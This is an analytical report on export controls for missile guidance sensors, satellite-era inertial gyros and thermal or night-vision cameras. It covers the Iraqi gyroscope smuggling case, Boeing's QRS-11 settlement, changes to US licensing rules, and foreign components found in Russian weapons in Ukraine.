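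The plant dismantled submarine-launched nuclear missiles under an arms-control treaty. According to Orlov (1998), in *800 Russian Gyroscopes to Iraq*, workers cut up the missiles and sorted the remains into copper, tin and intact gyroscopes. The gyroscopes were made for missiles with a range of more than 4,000 miles (6,400 km) and were far better than anything in a Scud.

In 1995 the plant agreed to sell parts for about 80 guidance systems, including 240 gyroscopes and 240 accelerometers. Gharbiya promised $120,000 on acceptance, or at most $250 per sensor. An Iraqi missile centre had agreed to pay him $3.9 million for a list of goods that included such instruments. The Iraqi price may have covered other items, but the gap suggests that these parts were hard for a buyer under embargo to get. Orlov reports that the plant never received its money.

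Russia's export controls did little to stop the sale. The plant first sold the parts to a front company in the same town, and export law did not cover sales inside Russia. Gharbiya then had the shipment declared as "micromotors", and it flew from Moscow to Amman on a scheduled airline. He had used a bribe to clear an earlier batch of samples.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who ran Iraq's arms industry, defected to Jordan. A week later an Iraqi official ordered at least some of the parts that had reached Baghdad thrown into the Tigris. In November Jordan seized 120 gyroscopes and 120 accelerometers after an intelligence tip. In December Iraqi divers under UN direction pulled 33 gyroscopes and 26 accelerometers out of the river. About 180 of the 480 sensors remained unaccounted for, enough for about 30 missiles.

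Russian prosecutors closed the case in 1998 without charging anyone, saying the plant had sold scrap metal. Russia belonged to the MTCR, but its new criminal code set no explicit penalty for exporting missile parts, and until November 1997 it had no regulation that made breaking the Iraq embargo illegal. Orlov and Potter point to an article on weapons of mass destruction that prosecutors could have used instead, and report signs that senior officials blocked its use. The control failed because Russia did not enforce it, even though the sensors were well above the threshold and came from a single identifiable plant.

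It is less clear how useful the parts were to Iraq. Orlov heard one account in which Kamel scolded Gharbiya for buying gyroscopes much more advanced than Iraq's missiles needed. To use them, engineers would have needed a stabilised platform to mount them on, documentation and technical support. Orlov and Potter stress that the Iraqis had samples tested at a Moscow gyroscope factory before shipment, so many of the instruments probably worked. Both accounts could be true, because a working gyroscope is only one part of a guidance system. Gharbiya also bought a rate table (a precision turntable for testing gyroscopes) and apparently machinery for making gyroscopes. Jordan seized the test equipment, but Orlov and Potter could not establish what happened to the machinery.

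UNMOVIC (2004), the UN inspection body of that period, found that Iraq still acquired components and equipment for making and testing missile guidance systems between 1999 and 2002. The Washington Times (2004), citing the findings of the American-led Iraq Survey Group, reported that an Iraqi intelligence officer bought 10 to 20 gyroscopes and 20 accelerometers from a Chinese firm in Beijing in 2001. At three accelerometers per missile, that is enough for six missiles. Smuggling could support a small programme, but Iraq was still so short of parts that it had to send an intelligence officer abroad for 20 accelerometers.

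### The QRS-11 and the airliners

The QRS-11 is a gyro on a chip that weighs 2 ounces (57 g) and uses a micromachined piece of quartz instead of a spinning wheel. Its maker, a unit of the Californian company BEI Technologies, first developed it for commercial use, according to FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners*. The armed forces then adopted it, partly because it was affordable, at $1,000–2,000.

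The chip's military uses included the guidance system of the Maverick, an American air-to-ground missile. On 30 July 1993 the State Department determined that the chip's capabilities were inherently military, which put it on the munitions list. The department was judging what the chip could be used for, and there was no published limit on drift that a buyer could check. Gibson Dunn (2006), an American law firm, noted that more than 80% of the chips reportedly went into commercial products.

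In 2000 Boeing began using a standby flight instrument made by the French company Thales. It contained three of the chips and gave pilots a backup reading of the aircraft's orientation. Under the State Department's interpretation of its regulations, which export lawyers call the see-through rule, a munitions-list part kept its status inside a larger product. A single chip was therefore enough to make both the instrument and the airliner military items.

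Other control lists treat such parts more leniently. The Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment and Technology Annex* (1996) puts gyros and accelerometers in Category II, and according to *Item 9 Navigation Equipment*, governments could allow their free export inside a manned aircraft, ship or land vehicle. The Annex is stricter about Category I items. Any system that contains one is also in Category I, unless nobody can separate, remove or duplicate the item.

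The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) sets out the European Union's test for when a controlled part makes the whole product subject to export controls. The part must be the product's "principal element", and it must be feasible to remove it or use it for another purpose. Officials weigh the part's quantity, its value and the know-how it contains. Three chips worth at most $6,000 make up no more than 0.01% of the price of a $60 million airliner, so they could hardly have made the airliner subject to controls under this test.

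The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* reports that Boeing exported 94 airliners with the chip between 2000 and 2003, including 19 to China. Earlier accounts gave 96 airliners and 27 spare instruments. The State Department alleged that Thales had told Boeing in 2000 that it needed a licence. The department learned of the exports in 2003 and told Boeing to stop. In August 2003 Boeing replied that, in its lawyers' view, the department "did not have jurisdiction", and it kept exporting.

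The dispute became urgent the next month, when executives of China Southern Airlines arrived in Seattle to collect two Boeing 737s. Barnes Richardson's *Prudence a Necessity on Export Control Issues* (2005) recounts that the State Department told them the delivery needed a presidential waiver, because American sanctions had barred military exports to China since 1989. President Bush signed one after intense lobbying by Boeing. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2004) that colleagues had approved the transfer orally while Hurricane Isabel disrupted government work in Washington. Two senior members of Congress, Henry Hyde and Tom Lantos, protested that Boeing still needed an export licence, and that nobody had got China to promise not to divert the chips to its armed forces.

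Defense Department officials feared that Chinese engineers could copy the chip for their own missiles, or study it to learn how to counter American ones. The State Department's charges rested more on its authority, since the munitions list would be optional if exporters could overrule the department on their own lawyers' advice. It accused Boeing of "blatant disregard" for the department and of false statements on shipping documents.

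Boeing called the chip "relatively unsophisticated", and its executives argued that an enemy could get one more easily than by buying a $60 million jet and taking its instruments apart. The company also said it had relied in good faith on legal advice. Several Airbus, Bombardier and Embraer models carried the same Thales instrument, so refusing to sell Boeings would not by itself have kept the chip from Chinese airlines.

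The Pentagon's own estimate partly supported Boeing. The official told The Washington Times that the Pentagon had concluded that trying to remove the chip from the aircraft would ruin it 70% of the time. The 19 aircraft sent to China carried 57 chips, three in each instrument, so about 17 would survive removal. That would be an extremely expensive way to supply a missile factory. However, a 70% failure rate is weak protection against copying. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one intact chip from a single instrument is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A copyist would still have to work out how to manufacture the chip.

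Boeing had the better argument about the practical danger, and the government soon adopted much of it. But in March 2006 the company acknowledged that the State Department has the legal authority to decide which technologies count as defence items, and agreed to pay $15 million, then the largest fine under the Arms Export Control Act. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kid Gloves* (2006) notes that Boeing neither admitted nor denied the individual allegations. The settlement also required an independent compliance officer for two years and an outside audit. Two makers of aircraft equipment, Goodrich and L-3, agreed to a separate $7 million settlement over the same chip, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich, and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS 11 Penalties* (2006).

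### The exemptions of 2004 and 2007

By the time Boeing paid, the rule it had broken no longer applied to its airliners. In January 2004 the State Department, over the Pentagon's opposition, removed QRS-11 chips from the munitions list when they were part of a civil standby instrument. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004) put the change into effect on 9 February. The Commerce Department now controlled any QRS-11 that was inside a standby instrument or on its way to a factory that would install it in one. The State Department still controlled loose chips for any other purpose, as well as the technology for making the chip.

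The bureau put the chip in a catch-all entry for avionics not specified elsewhere, which suggests that it performed below the ordinary dual-use thresholds. The bureau still kept unusually strict conditions on it. Anyone sending the chip abroad for installation needed a licence for every country except Canada. American rules normally exempt a foreign product with only a small share of American content, but the bureau made no such exception for this chip, so a foreign-built airliner with one in its standby instrument remained subject to American export law even if nothing else in it was American.

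The exemption soon became too narrow, because manufacturers began to put the chip in main instruments and automatic flight controls as well. The State Department extended its exemption to these in June 2007. Export Law Blog's *DDTC Still Can't Find Its Way With Inertial Navigational Chips* complained that the change would have no effect until the Commerce Department amended its own rules. Commerce did not do so until 7 November, when its Bureau of Industry and Security published *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007).

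A year later the State Department had a more general rule for parts integral to certified civil aircraft (Avionics News, 2008). Parts classed as "significant military equipment", as the QRS-11 had been, generally still required an individual decision. Officials spent several years rewriting the rules for one $2,000 part as its civil uses multiplied. A performance threshold would have avoided much of this work, because a manufacturer could have measured the part's performance to find out whether it needed a licence.

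### Where the thresholds stand

Cars and phones brought inertial sensors to a much larger market than airliners had. A 2007 post on Export Law Blog said that falling prices were putting quartz gyros into the navigation and stability systems of cars, so drivers might soon own an export-controlled part without knowing it. Apple added a micromachined gyro to the iPhone in 2010. Phone makers have since sold more than a billion smartphones in most years, nearly all with an accelerometer and most with a gyro.

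Most of these sensors performed far below the control thresholds, so governments did not have to give up control of them. The pressure to change the limits came from better micromachined sensors in the middle of the performance range. Comparing the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012) with Hong Kong's 2025 list shows which limits moved. In each row, a sensor or system needs a licence if its error is smaller than the limit.

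| Item | 2012 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gyros that measure less than 500 degrees per second | 0.5 degrees per hour | 0.5 degrees per hour |
| Gyros that measure 500 degrees per second or more | 40 degrees per hour | 4 degrees per hour |
| Accelerometers for up to 15 g | 130 millionths of gravity | 130 millionths of gravity |
| Accelerometers for 15–100 g | 5,000 millionths of gravity | 1,250 millionths of gravity |
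| Aircraft navigation systems | 0.8 nautical miles per hour | 0.8 nautical miles per hour |

The limits on the more accurate sensors did not change, but those on rugged, less accurate ones became four to ten times less restrictive. The *Commerce Control List* (2001) had no separate entry for fast gyros, so governments introduced that limit after 2001, and they had loosened it tenfold by 2025. The most likely explanation for the looser limits is that civil manufacturers began to produce sensors good enough to cross the old ones. Gyros and accelerometers for guidance that work above 100 g, such as those in gun-fired shells, still need a licence whatever their accuracy.

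The unchanged limits are only indirect evidence that the best sensors remain scarce, since governments may also keep a threshold because few civil companies complain about it. Even the older MTCR guide listed companies in 13 countries that made controlled accelerometers and in 14 that made controlled gyros, with China and North Korea in both groups. A large state with an electronics industry has therefore probably always been able to get the best grades, although Iraq, which had no such industry, had to buy them from a scrapyard.

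Governments have also kept controls on the equipment used to make and test these sensors. Hong Kong's 2025 list covers machines for winding the fibre coils in optical gyros and instruments that measure the mirrors in laser gyros to half a millionth of a millimetre. It also covers source code for inertial navigation equipment, even when the equipment is below the control thresholds. The Missile Technology Control Regime (2024) lists centrifuges, balancing machines and rate tables, the kind of turntable that Gharbiya bought in Moscow. Controlling such equipment is more promising than controlling the sensors, because far fewer buyers need it and its purchase may reveal an attempt to produce or calibrate accurate gyros.

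## Did controls on thermal cameras and night vision survive the growth of civil demand?

Satellite receivers and inertial sensors locate a weapon, but to hit a moving target at night, the weapon or the person aiming it must also see the target, so governments restrict exports of night vision equipment. Controls on the cheapest thermal cameras weakened as firefighters, building inspectors and security companies began to buy them. The United States no longer requires licences to export many of these cameras to allies, but it still checks military buyers elsewhere. Controls on sensors not built into cameras, cooled detectors and the best image intensifiers have lasted better.

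### How night vision works

An image intensifier amplifies the little light there is at night, so it works by starlight but not in total darkness. Light enters a tube and strikes a coating called a photocathode, which releases electrons. A thin plate full of microscopic channels multiplies the electrons, and a phosphor screen turns them into visible light. Engineers sort these tubes into generations, with later ones giving a brighter, sharper image.

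Thermal cameras need no outside light, because they detect the infrared radiation that objects give off. The hotter the object, the shorter the wavelength at which it radiates most strongly:

wavelength (in millionths of a metre) ≈ 2,898 / temperature (in kelvins)

A human body at 310 K (37 °C) radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 9.3 millionths of a metre, and a 600 K exhaust pipe at about 4.8 millionths.

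In a cooled detector, incoming infrared radiation frees electrons directly. The detector's own heat would also free electrons, so a small refrigerator cools it, often to about −200 °C. Cooling makes the detector very sensitive, but the Department of Energy's *HRP Job Aid Cameras*, a guide for staff who handle export-controlled property, describes the cooling systems as usually heavy, bulky and expensive.

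A microbolometer is a grid of tiny plates suspended above a silicon chip. Infrared radiation warms each plate by a small fraction of a degree, which changes its electrical resistance, and the chip measures the change. A microbolometer needs no refrigeration, and although it is less sensitive than a cooled detector, it is good enough for most civil uses.

Microbolometers became cheap partly because they have no cooler to buy or maintain. Manufacturers also make them on silicon wafers with much the same equipment as ordinary chips, so the cost of each one falls as volume grows and pixels shrink. Reducing the width of a pixel from 25 to 12 micrometres lets about four times as many sensors of the same resolution fit on a wafer. In 2014 the American company FLIR released a thermal camera for the iPhone at about $350. The Department of Energy guide lists more capable products, from a $1,499 hand-held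 viewer to an $8,495 camera for boats.

The boat camera also illustrates what the number of pixels measures. Its sensor has 320 × 256 pixels, and the 320 columns cover a view 24 degrees wide, so each pixel covers 0.075 degrees. The guide says that it can detect a person in the water at 823 m. At that distance one pixel covers

823 × tan(0.075°) ≈ 1.1 m

so the person is a single warm dot. Recognising what the dot is takes many more pixels, and with the same lens angle, a sensor with twice as many columns can recognise the same object about twice as far away. A limit on pixels therefore restricts the distance at which a camera is useful, but it does not prevent military use.

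### The limit of 9 frames a second

Export controls also depend on a camera's frame rate, the number of images it produces each second, measured in hertz (Hz). An uncooled camera that runs at 9 Hz or less falls outside the main American control entry, and exporters can send it to civil users in almost any country without a licence. According to the Department of Energy, many manufacturers offer the same model in "fast" and "slow" versions. The slow version has a built-in limit, like the speed cut-off in a satellite receiver.

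The 9 Hz limit was meant to separate cameras for inspecting and watching from cameras for tracking and aiming. A US rule published in the Federal Register in May 2009 explains that a camera with a higher frame rate generally captures more detail about the path of a moving object, but it gives no reason for choosing 9 Hz in particular.

At 9 Hz, 0.11 seconds pass between images. A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) moves 2.2 m in that time, compared with 33 cm between the images of a 60 Hz camera, so a 9 Hz camera is poor at following vehicles. A walking person moves only about 17 cm between images at 9 Hz, and a roof being inspected for leaks doesn't move. The 9 Hz limit therefore makes sense for restricting cameras that could aim at fast targets, but it makes little difference to a sentry watching a fence.

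Military buyers did use slow cameras. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, proposed in February 2016, reported that a review by several government departments had found 9 Hz cameras in foreign military goods. One company replied that it knew of no such case. In the final text, published under the same title that October, the bureau answered that slow cameras were "being used and advertised in foreign military commodities". It named no products, so it is hard to judge how common this was. But the claim is believable, because armies also need to watch fences and roads.

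The limit was also vulnerable to software changes. In 2009 the bureau began to require a licence for software that could raise a camera's frame rate above 9 Hz, because people could use it on cameras already abroad. Officials evidently thought the sensors in some slow cameras could run faster.

### The 2009 rule

Before May 2009, an American company needed a licence to send a faster uncooled camera anywhere except Canada. European companies could ship such cameras within the European Union and to seven other countries without individual licences, and Japan issued bulk licences for a similar group of destinations.

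The 2009 rule removed the licence requirement for exporting some thermal cameras to 36 destinations, most of them in Europe. It covered cameras with no more than 111,000 pixels and a frame rate of no more than 60 Hz, unless the buyer planned to build them into another civil product. The pixel limit is just above the 110,592 pixels of a standard 384 × 288 sensor. In exchange, exporters had to file reports twice a year giving the buyer, model and serial number of these cameras.

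The bureau expected its rule to save 1,750 hours of paperwork a year. It estimated that each application took 70 minutes, so it expected about 1,500 fewer applications a year. The new reports would take only 60 hours a year in total.

The same rule added controls on military use. Exporters now needed a licence if they knew a camera was going to a military user in any country except Canada, even a NATO ally. A foreign company that built one of these cameras into military equipment needed American permission to export the equipment, however small the American share of its value. The rule made an exception when the armed forces of an allied country took the equipment on deployment.

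If a French company put a $5,000 American camera into a $5 million armoured vehicle (invented figures), it would need a US licence to sell the vehicle to Brazil, even though the camera made up only 0.1% of the price. Boeing faced the same kind of rule over the QRS-11 gyroscope. A European arms maker could avoid this requirement by buying a European camera.

Matthew Borman, a Commerce Department official, said in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) that American camera companies could now "more effectively compete in their major markets". The bureau had stopped checking most civil sales to allies individually and turned its attention to military ones, replacing part of a performance threshold with an end-use control.

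### What the 2012 survey found

Three years later, the government had much better information about the industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012) reports a survey of 45 companies, divisions and sellers that dealt in night vision components and equipment. The survey asked about their products, foreign competitors and sales from 2007 to 2010. Respondents decided whether to call a product "military-use-only" or "dual-use", and these labels did not affect its legal status.

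The assessment's best-known figure is a rise from 310,389 to 498,406 units between 2007 and 2010. Its summary describes this as growth in dual-use exports. The body of the assessment gives the same two numbers as the total quantity of night vision components and equipment sold, and the figures for individual products show that this description is the right one:

- In 2010 the companies exported 74,098 uncooled cameras and 30,432 devices with image intensifiers. They sold 124,290 and 92,223 of these in the United States.
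- They exported fewer loose intensifier tubes than they sold at home, and the assessment's comparison with another product implies home sales of about 115,000.
- Exports of everything else appear to have come to only a few thousand.

Total exports in 2010 were therefore at most about 225,000, less than half of 498,406. The larger number covers sales at home and abroad, for military and civil use. It also includes both loose components and finished products, so a tube sold to a goggle maker may be counted again as part of the goggles.

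Unit sales grew by 61% in three years, but revenue fell over the same period from $5.4 billion to $4.6 billion, after a peak of $7.2 billion in 2009. Average revenue per unit dropped from about $17,400 to $9,200. Part of that drop may come from a change in what the companies sold, but it is consistent with cheap cameras becoming more important in the market.

Exports of dual-use uncooled cameras rose by 68% in 2010, the first full year under the new rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted the timing. The rule probably helped, but domestic sales of the same cameras also jumped that year, and the economy was recovering from a deep recession.

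The survey also undermined the pixel threshold. In 2010 the companies offered 57 models of uncooled camera for military use only, and 27 of them had 111,000 pixels or fewer. The bureau concluded that the size of an uncooled sensor does not indicate a military application. The companies said military products differed in other ways, such as weapon mounts, rugged packaging and higher frame rates. Only 12 of the 45 companies made both military and dual-use products, so most could not compare the two from their own experience.

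### Industry's objections in 2015 and 2016

The survey was part of a wider reform meant to draw a clear line between the munitions list and the dual-use list. In May 2015 the State and Commerce Departments published their first attempt to do this for night vision. The State Department's part (Federal Register, 2015) included an entry for weapon sights with certain infrared sensors or image intensifier tubes.

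The Commerce Department received 60 comments on its half of the proposal. Many companies complained that even where the line was clear, it put products in normal commercial use on the munitions list. Others said that new terms such as "permanently encapsulated sensor assembly" made the rules harder to apply. The most common complaint was that American companies and research institutions would lose business to foreign suppliers of the same goods. The proposal also covered some maintenance software and know-how, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later accepted that this would probably have required licences for ordinary car repairs.

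The second attempt, in February 2016, dropped those provisions and drew 20 comments. Eleven called it an improvement, and none thought it worse. But the bureau now wanted to abolish the special treatment of 2009, believing that a newer licence exemption for allies made it unnecessary. Two companies objected, and one explained that the newer exemption had stricter conditions and would put American companies at a disadvantage to European and Japanese ones. The bureau agreed and kept the 2009 arrangement.

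Officials conceded less on sales to military users. The final rule extended the licence requirement for sales to armed forces to a much wider range of night vision products, including 9 Hz cameras. Companies protested that no other country treated these cameras as dual-use goods, and that shops sold many of them cheaply to consumers. One pointed out that the same security camera would need a licence for a military base but not for a factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the requirement applied only if the exporter knew or had reason to know about the military use. This condition made the rule easier to follow but also to evade, since a consumer product can pass through several resellers before it reaches an army.

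Companies also asked the bureau to raise the pixel limit to 328,000, which one of them called the new industry standard. (A sensor of 640 × 512 has 327,680 pixels.) The bureau refused, but it relaxed the rule on foreign military equipment containing American sensors. Equipment going to a country under a US arms embargo still fell under American law if it contained even the smallest American part. For other destinations, American law now applied only if controlled American content exceeded 25% of the equipment's value. In the armoured vehicle example, the French company could now sell to Brazil without US permission.

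In its own final rule, the Department of State (2016) removed some items from the munitions list and described the rest more precisely. But the government had not settled on a direction. Visual Compliance's *increase of controls infrared detection items* (2017) reported that in January 2017 the Commerce Department asked the public how tightening the new infrared controls further would affect them.

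### The 2024 relaxation

The next major change loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) ended the special licence requirement for most night vision products going to the armed forces of close allies. Officials had approved thousands of applications for these licences over the previous decade and denied none, so they decided to spend their time on riskier sales.

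A licence requirement may be useful even if the record shows no denials. It may discourage suspicious buyers from applying, and in 2009 the bureau had also wanted to learn who was using the cameras. Both benefits are small when the buyer is an allied army, so the bureau's reasoning is convincing for those countries. The record does not show how many sales the controls prevented elsewhere.

The bureau also noted that thermal cameras had become "mainstream commercial products", and that many buildings used them during the Covid-19 pandemic to check visitors for fever. Before the rule change, exporting a camera to an allied barracks for this purpose required a licence. Foreign manufacturers, including some in China, now made these products in quantity. The bureau acknowledged that its expanded controls, together with this foreign production, had restricted American exports and increased competition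 from foreign products.

The American limits do little to restrict other countries' products, as the war in Ukraine shows. Both armies have flown Chinese commercial drones such as DJI's Mavic 3T, whose thermal camera has 640 × 512 pixels (about 328,000) and runs at 30 Hz, well above the limits of 111,000 pixels and 9 Hz. Only the Chinese government can license exports of these drones from China, and it introduced its own controls on some drone parts in 2023.

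Much of the American system remains. The eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of certain cameras*, the official online text of the rule as of August 2026, still requires a licence to supply even a 9 Hz camera to military users outside the group of close allies. It also requires one for cameras that a buyer intends to build into foreign military equipment, unless the cameras are going to Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom.

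### Did controls create the foreign makers?

American companies have often argued that strict controls drove customers to foreign suppliers and helped those suppliers grow. The 2012 survey partly supports this. American companies exported only a few hundred loose uncooled sensors, known as arrays, in the years it covered. Some of them blamed the munitions list, which covered most arrays and discouraged foreign customers. France also kept arrays on its munitions list but licensed them more freely, even for sale to China. The surveyed companies named 106 foreign competitors in 23 countries, including eight in China and eleven in Israel.

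The American share of world exports in the customs categories that cover night vision also fell, from 18.6% in 2002 to 8.2% in 2010, but those categories include many other goods. American exports grew in value over most of the period, but other countries' exports grew faster. The European Union's share fell too, although its companies worked under lighter rules. China and South Korea gained the most. That pattern looks more like the general shift of electronics manufacturing to East Asia than an effect of American licensing.

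Comparing products gives a better test. The table shows the market in 2010 as the surveyed companies described it.

| Product | American makers and sellers | Dual-use product lines | Military-only product lines | Foreign competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncooled arrays | 11 | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Uncooled cameras | 31 | 99 | 37 | 60 |
| Cooled arrays | 10 | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| Cooled cameras | 20 | 30 | 68 | 36 |
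| Image intensifier tubes | 4 | 24 | 2 | 6 |
| Devices with intensifier tubes | 9 | 28 | 21 | 19 |

Differences in civil demand and in how hard each component is to make explain the number of foreign makers better than strict controls do. The munitions list covered most uncooled arrays, cooled arrays and intensifier tubes, so if strict controls were the main cause of foreign competition, all three should have had similar numbers of foreign makers. There were 25 for uncooled arrays, 10 for cooled arrays and 6 for tubes.

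American camera companies' own purchases support the same conclusion. Of the 25 that bought uncooled arrays from other companies, 13 bought at least some abroad, mainly from ULIS in France and SCD in Israel. An American company needs no export licence to buy an American array for a camera it makes in the United States, so many of these companies must have chosen foreign arrays for their price, quality or availability.

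Foreign makers would therefore very probably have appeared without American controls, but the controls gave them customers. This was especially true for loose arrays and for cameras in military equipment, where American products came with legal obligations that French ones did not. Nobody has measured how many sales American firms lost as a result. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its rules had not heavily affected American exports when the commercial market was new, and that the harm came later, as the controls expanded and foreign production grew. The same licence requirement did more harm to American exporters once customers had more alternatives.

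### The products that stayed scarce

Cooled cameras never became a mass-market product. American companies exported fewer than 2,000 in 2010, compared with more than 74,000 uncooled ones, and offered more than twice as many military lines of cooled cameras as dual-use lines. The refrigerator that cools the sensor keeps the price high, and few civil users need the extra sensitivity. Governments could keep strict controls on these cameras without affecting many civil buyers.

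Hunters, police officers and wildlife researchers also use image intensifiers, but unlike uncooled cameras, these stayed scarce because few companies can make the tubes. The survey found only three American manufacturers, and the foreign competitors that American companies named most often were Photonis in France and Harder Digital in Germany. Having so few suppliers makes a control much easier to coordinate than one on uncooled cameras. But the companies also named competitors in Russia, so the United States and its allies did not control all of the supply.

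A measurable threshold helps control part of this market. The State Department keeps control of weapon sights that contain a third-generation tube, or a second-generation tube whose photocathode produces more than 350 microamperes per lumen. This threshold identifies good tubes but doesn't separate military tubes from civil ones, since the survey counted 35 dual-use models of third-generation or later tubes and only two military ones. The rule therefore relies largely on the words "weapon sights" to separate military products from civil ones.

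The United States is also stricter about loose arrays than about finished cameras. It still requires a licence to send an array to a close ally, and it excludes arrays, and the know-how for making them, from its main licence exemption for allies. When a company sells a complete camera for boats, officials know roughly what the buyer will do with it, whereas a loose array could go into a fire-detection system or a missile. Most array buyers are camera factories, which are far fewer and easier to check than people who buy cameras. These controls can slow a country that wants to start making thermal cameras, but they come too late to stop China, which already makes them.

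Officials took the same approach to high-speed cameras, which weapons laboratories use to study how explosives compress the core of a nuclear bomb. The 2024 rule relaxed controls on thermal cameras but added one on cameras that can record at least 13.43 billion pixels a second at 205,000 frames a second, or about 256 × 256 pixels per frame. The Department of Energy guide lists a high-speed camera that starts at $150,000, so there are few buyers and officials can examine each one.

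## What do captured Russian and Iranian weapons show about denying parts?

Controls on receivers, inertial sensors and cameras mostly apply to parts above a performance threshold. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies also tried to deny Russia ordinary electronics. Investigators in Ukraine have since examined hundreds of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons and keep finding recently made Western parts. Trade data indicate the controls cut Russia's imports sharply in 2022 and pushed much of the trade through China and Hong Kong. But neither the wreckage nor the trade data can show how many more weapons Russia would have built without the controls.

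### How investigators trace a part

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation, has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. Its teams photograph weapons where they find them and record the markings on the surviving parts in a database. Hayes (2025), in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, a report written with CAR, counts well over 12,000 components recorded since the invasion.

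Most chips carry a maker's mark and a part number, and some carry a date code. In a common format, the first two digits give the year and the last two the week, so 2607 means the seventh week of 2026. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes the wreck of a Geran-4, a Russian jet-powered attack drone that Ukrainian forces shot down over Kyiv region on 12 August 2026. It held nearly 100 foreign parts, 12 of them with readable dates. Seven dated from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024, so none of the 12 came from a pre-war stockpile. An American company had made the newest about five months before the drone was shot down.

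A brand does not reliably show where a part was made, because many companies pay factories abroad to make the chips they design. The Geran-4 contained a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, a Franco-Italian company headquartered in Switzerland, but the chip's markings indicated assembly in Malaysia. Manufacturers have also confirmed to CAR that some parts are counterfeit.

To find out who sold a part, CAR sends the part's markings to the manufacturer, asks who bought it, and then asks that buyer the same question. It made more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025. In one case, it traced two components from the navigation electronics of North Korean ballistic missiles fired at Ukraine. A European company had made them in November 2017 and March 2021 and legally shipped each to a Hong Kong distributor about a month later. The reported customers were three Chinese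 wholesalers, one of which had attended trade shows with North Korea since at least 2009. CAR could not trace the parts further.

Hundreds of the supply chains CAR examined led back to a few large distributors. Controls may therefore be easier to enforce on these distributors than on the roughly 300 manufacturers whose marks CAR has found.

Investigators can also trace parts through customs records. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, used them to follow one type of programmable chip, designed by the American company Xilinx, from a seller in Shenzhen to an importer in Moscow in 2023. Such records show that a type of chip entered Russia, but they cannot link a shipment to a particular missile.

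### What the weapons contained

In an early count published in August 2022, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reported at least 450 types of foreign electronic component in 27 Russian military systems (*Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics*, 2022). American companies had apparently made 317 of them, according to Euromaidan Press's *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Many were types used in household goods such as microwave ovens and needed no export licence (RUSI, *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says*, 2022).

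The largest public list is War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, a database run by Ukrainian military intelligence. On 13 November 2026 it listed 6,377 components from 214 weapon units. An earlier version, War & Sanctions' *Components in the aggressor's weapon* (2025), listed 4,876 components from 170 units in June 2025. The average rose only from 29 components per unit to 30. The list grew because investigators examined more weapons, so its growth doesn't show that Russia was using more foreign parts in each one.

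Dependence on foreign parts varies widely between weapons. In a sample of 3,211 components that CAR recovered from Russian missiles and drones, Russian companies had made 36% of the missile parts but only 7% of the drone parts. The table adds figures from individual weapons, including two newer drones described in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026).

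| Weapon | Parts counted | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Kh-69, a Russian cruise missile (August 2024) | 466 | Almost half Russian |
| 20 Shahed-type drones, Iranian and Russian (2022–2024) | More than 1,400 with an identified brand | All but 15 foreign |
| KN-23 or KN-24, a North Korean ballistic missile (January 2024) | More than 290 | All foreign |
| Geran-4, a Russian jet drone (August 2026) | 98 foreign | 76 American, 10 Chinese, 12 other |
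| Geran-5, a larger Russian jet drone (September 2026) | 115 foreign | 81 American, 11 Chinese, 23 other |

Nearly all the parts in Shahed-type drones were ordinary commercial products. Hayes reports that very few met the thresholds of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Under American rules, some of the electronics that CAR found count as low-technology consumer goods, which a company can export without a licence unless it knows the buyer or use is forbidden. CAR has found no evidence that directly supports the US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo's 2022 statement to senators that Russia was stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for missile parts. A factory that can buy new chips from a distributor has little reason to take them from appliances.

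The best evidence that Russia replaced some of the parts it could no longer easily buy comes from the Kh-69 missile. Among its components, 29% of those made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023 and 94% of those made in 2024. These figures imply that only about a tenth of its foreign parts were made in 2023 or later. Slow delivery may explain some of the difference, since a foreign chip can spend months with distributors before it reaches Russia. But it probably doesn't explain most of it, because CAR found a Chinese company's component in a Shahed just over three months after the component was made.

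### The Common High Priority List

The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States drew up the Common High Priority List to direct attention to the goods that Russia's arms industry most needs. It has 50 customs codes in four tiers:

- Tier 1 covers integrated circuits, which Russia struggles to make and few companies elsewhere produce.
- Tier 2 covers other electronics for radio communication and satellite navigation, among other uses.
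- Tier 3 covers further electronic components, along with mechanical and optical parts such as bearings.
- Tier 4 covers machine tools and the equipment for making and testing electronics.

Other laws already restricted these goods, so the list itself bans nothing. Its purpose is to make companies look closely at buyers in third countries who might resell the goods to Russia. The list identifies the right kinds of goods. CAR compared it with the parts in the Kh-69, the North Korean missile and the Shahed-type drones, and found that it covered more than 90% of them. About 40% of the Kh-69's components and more than a quarter of the Shaheds' were in Tier 1.

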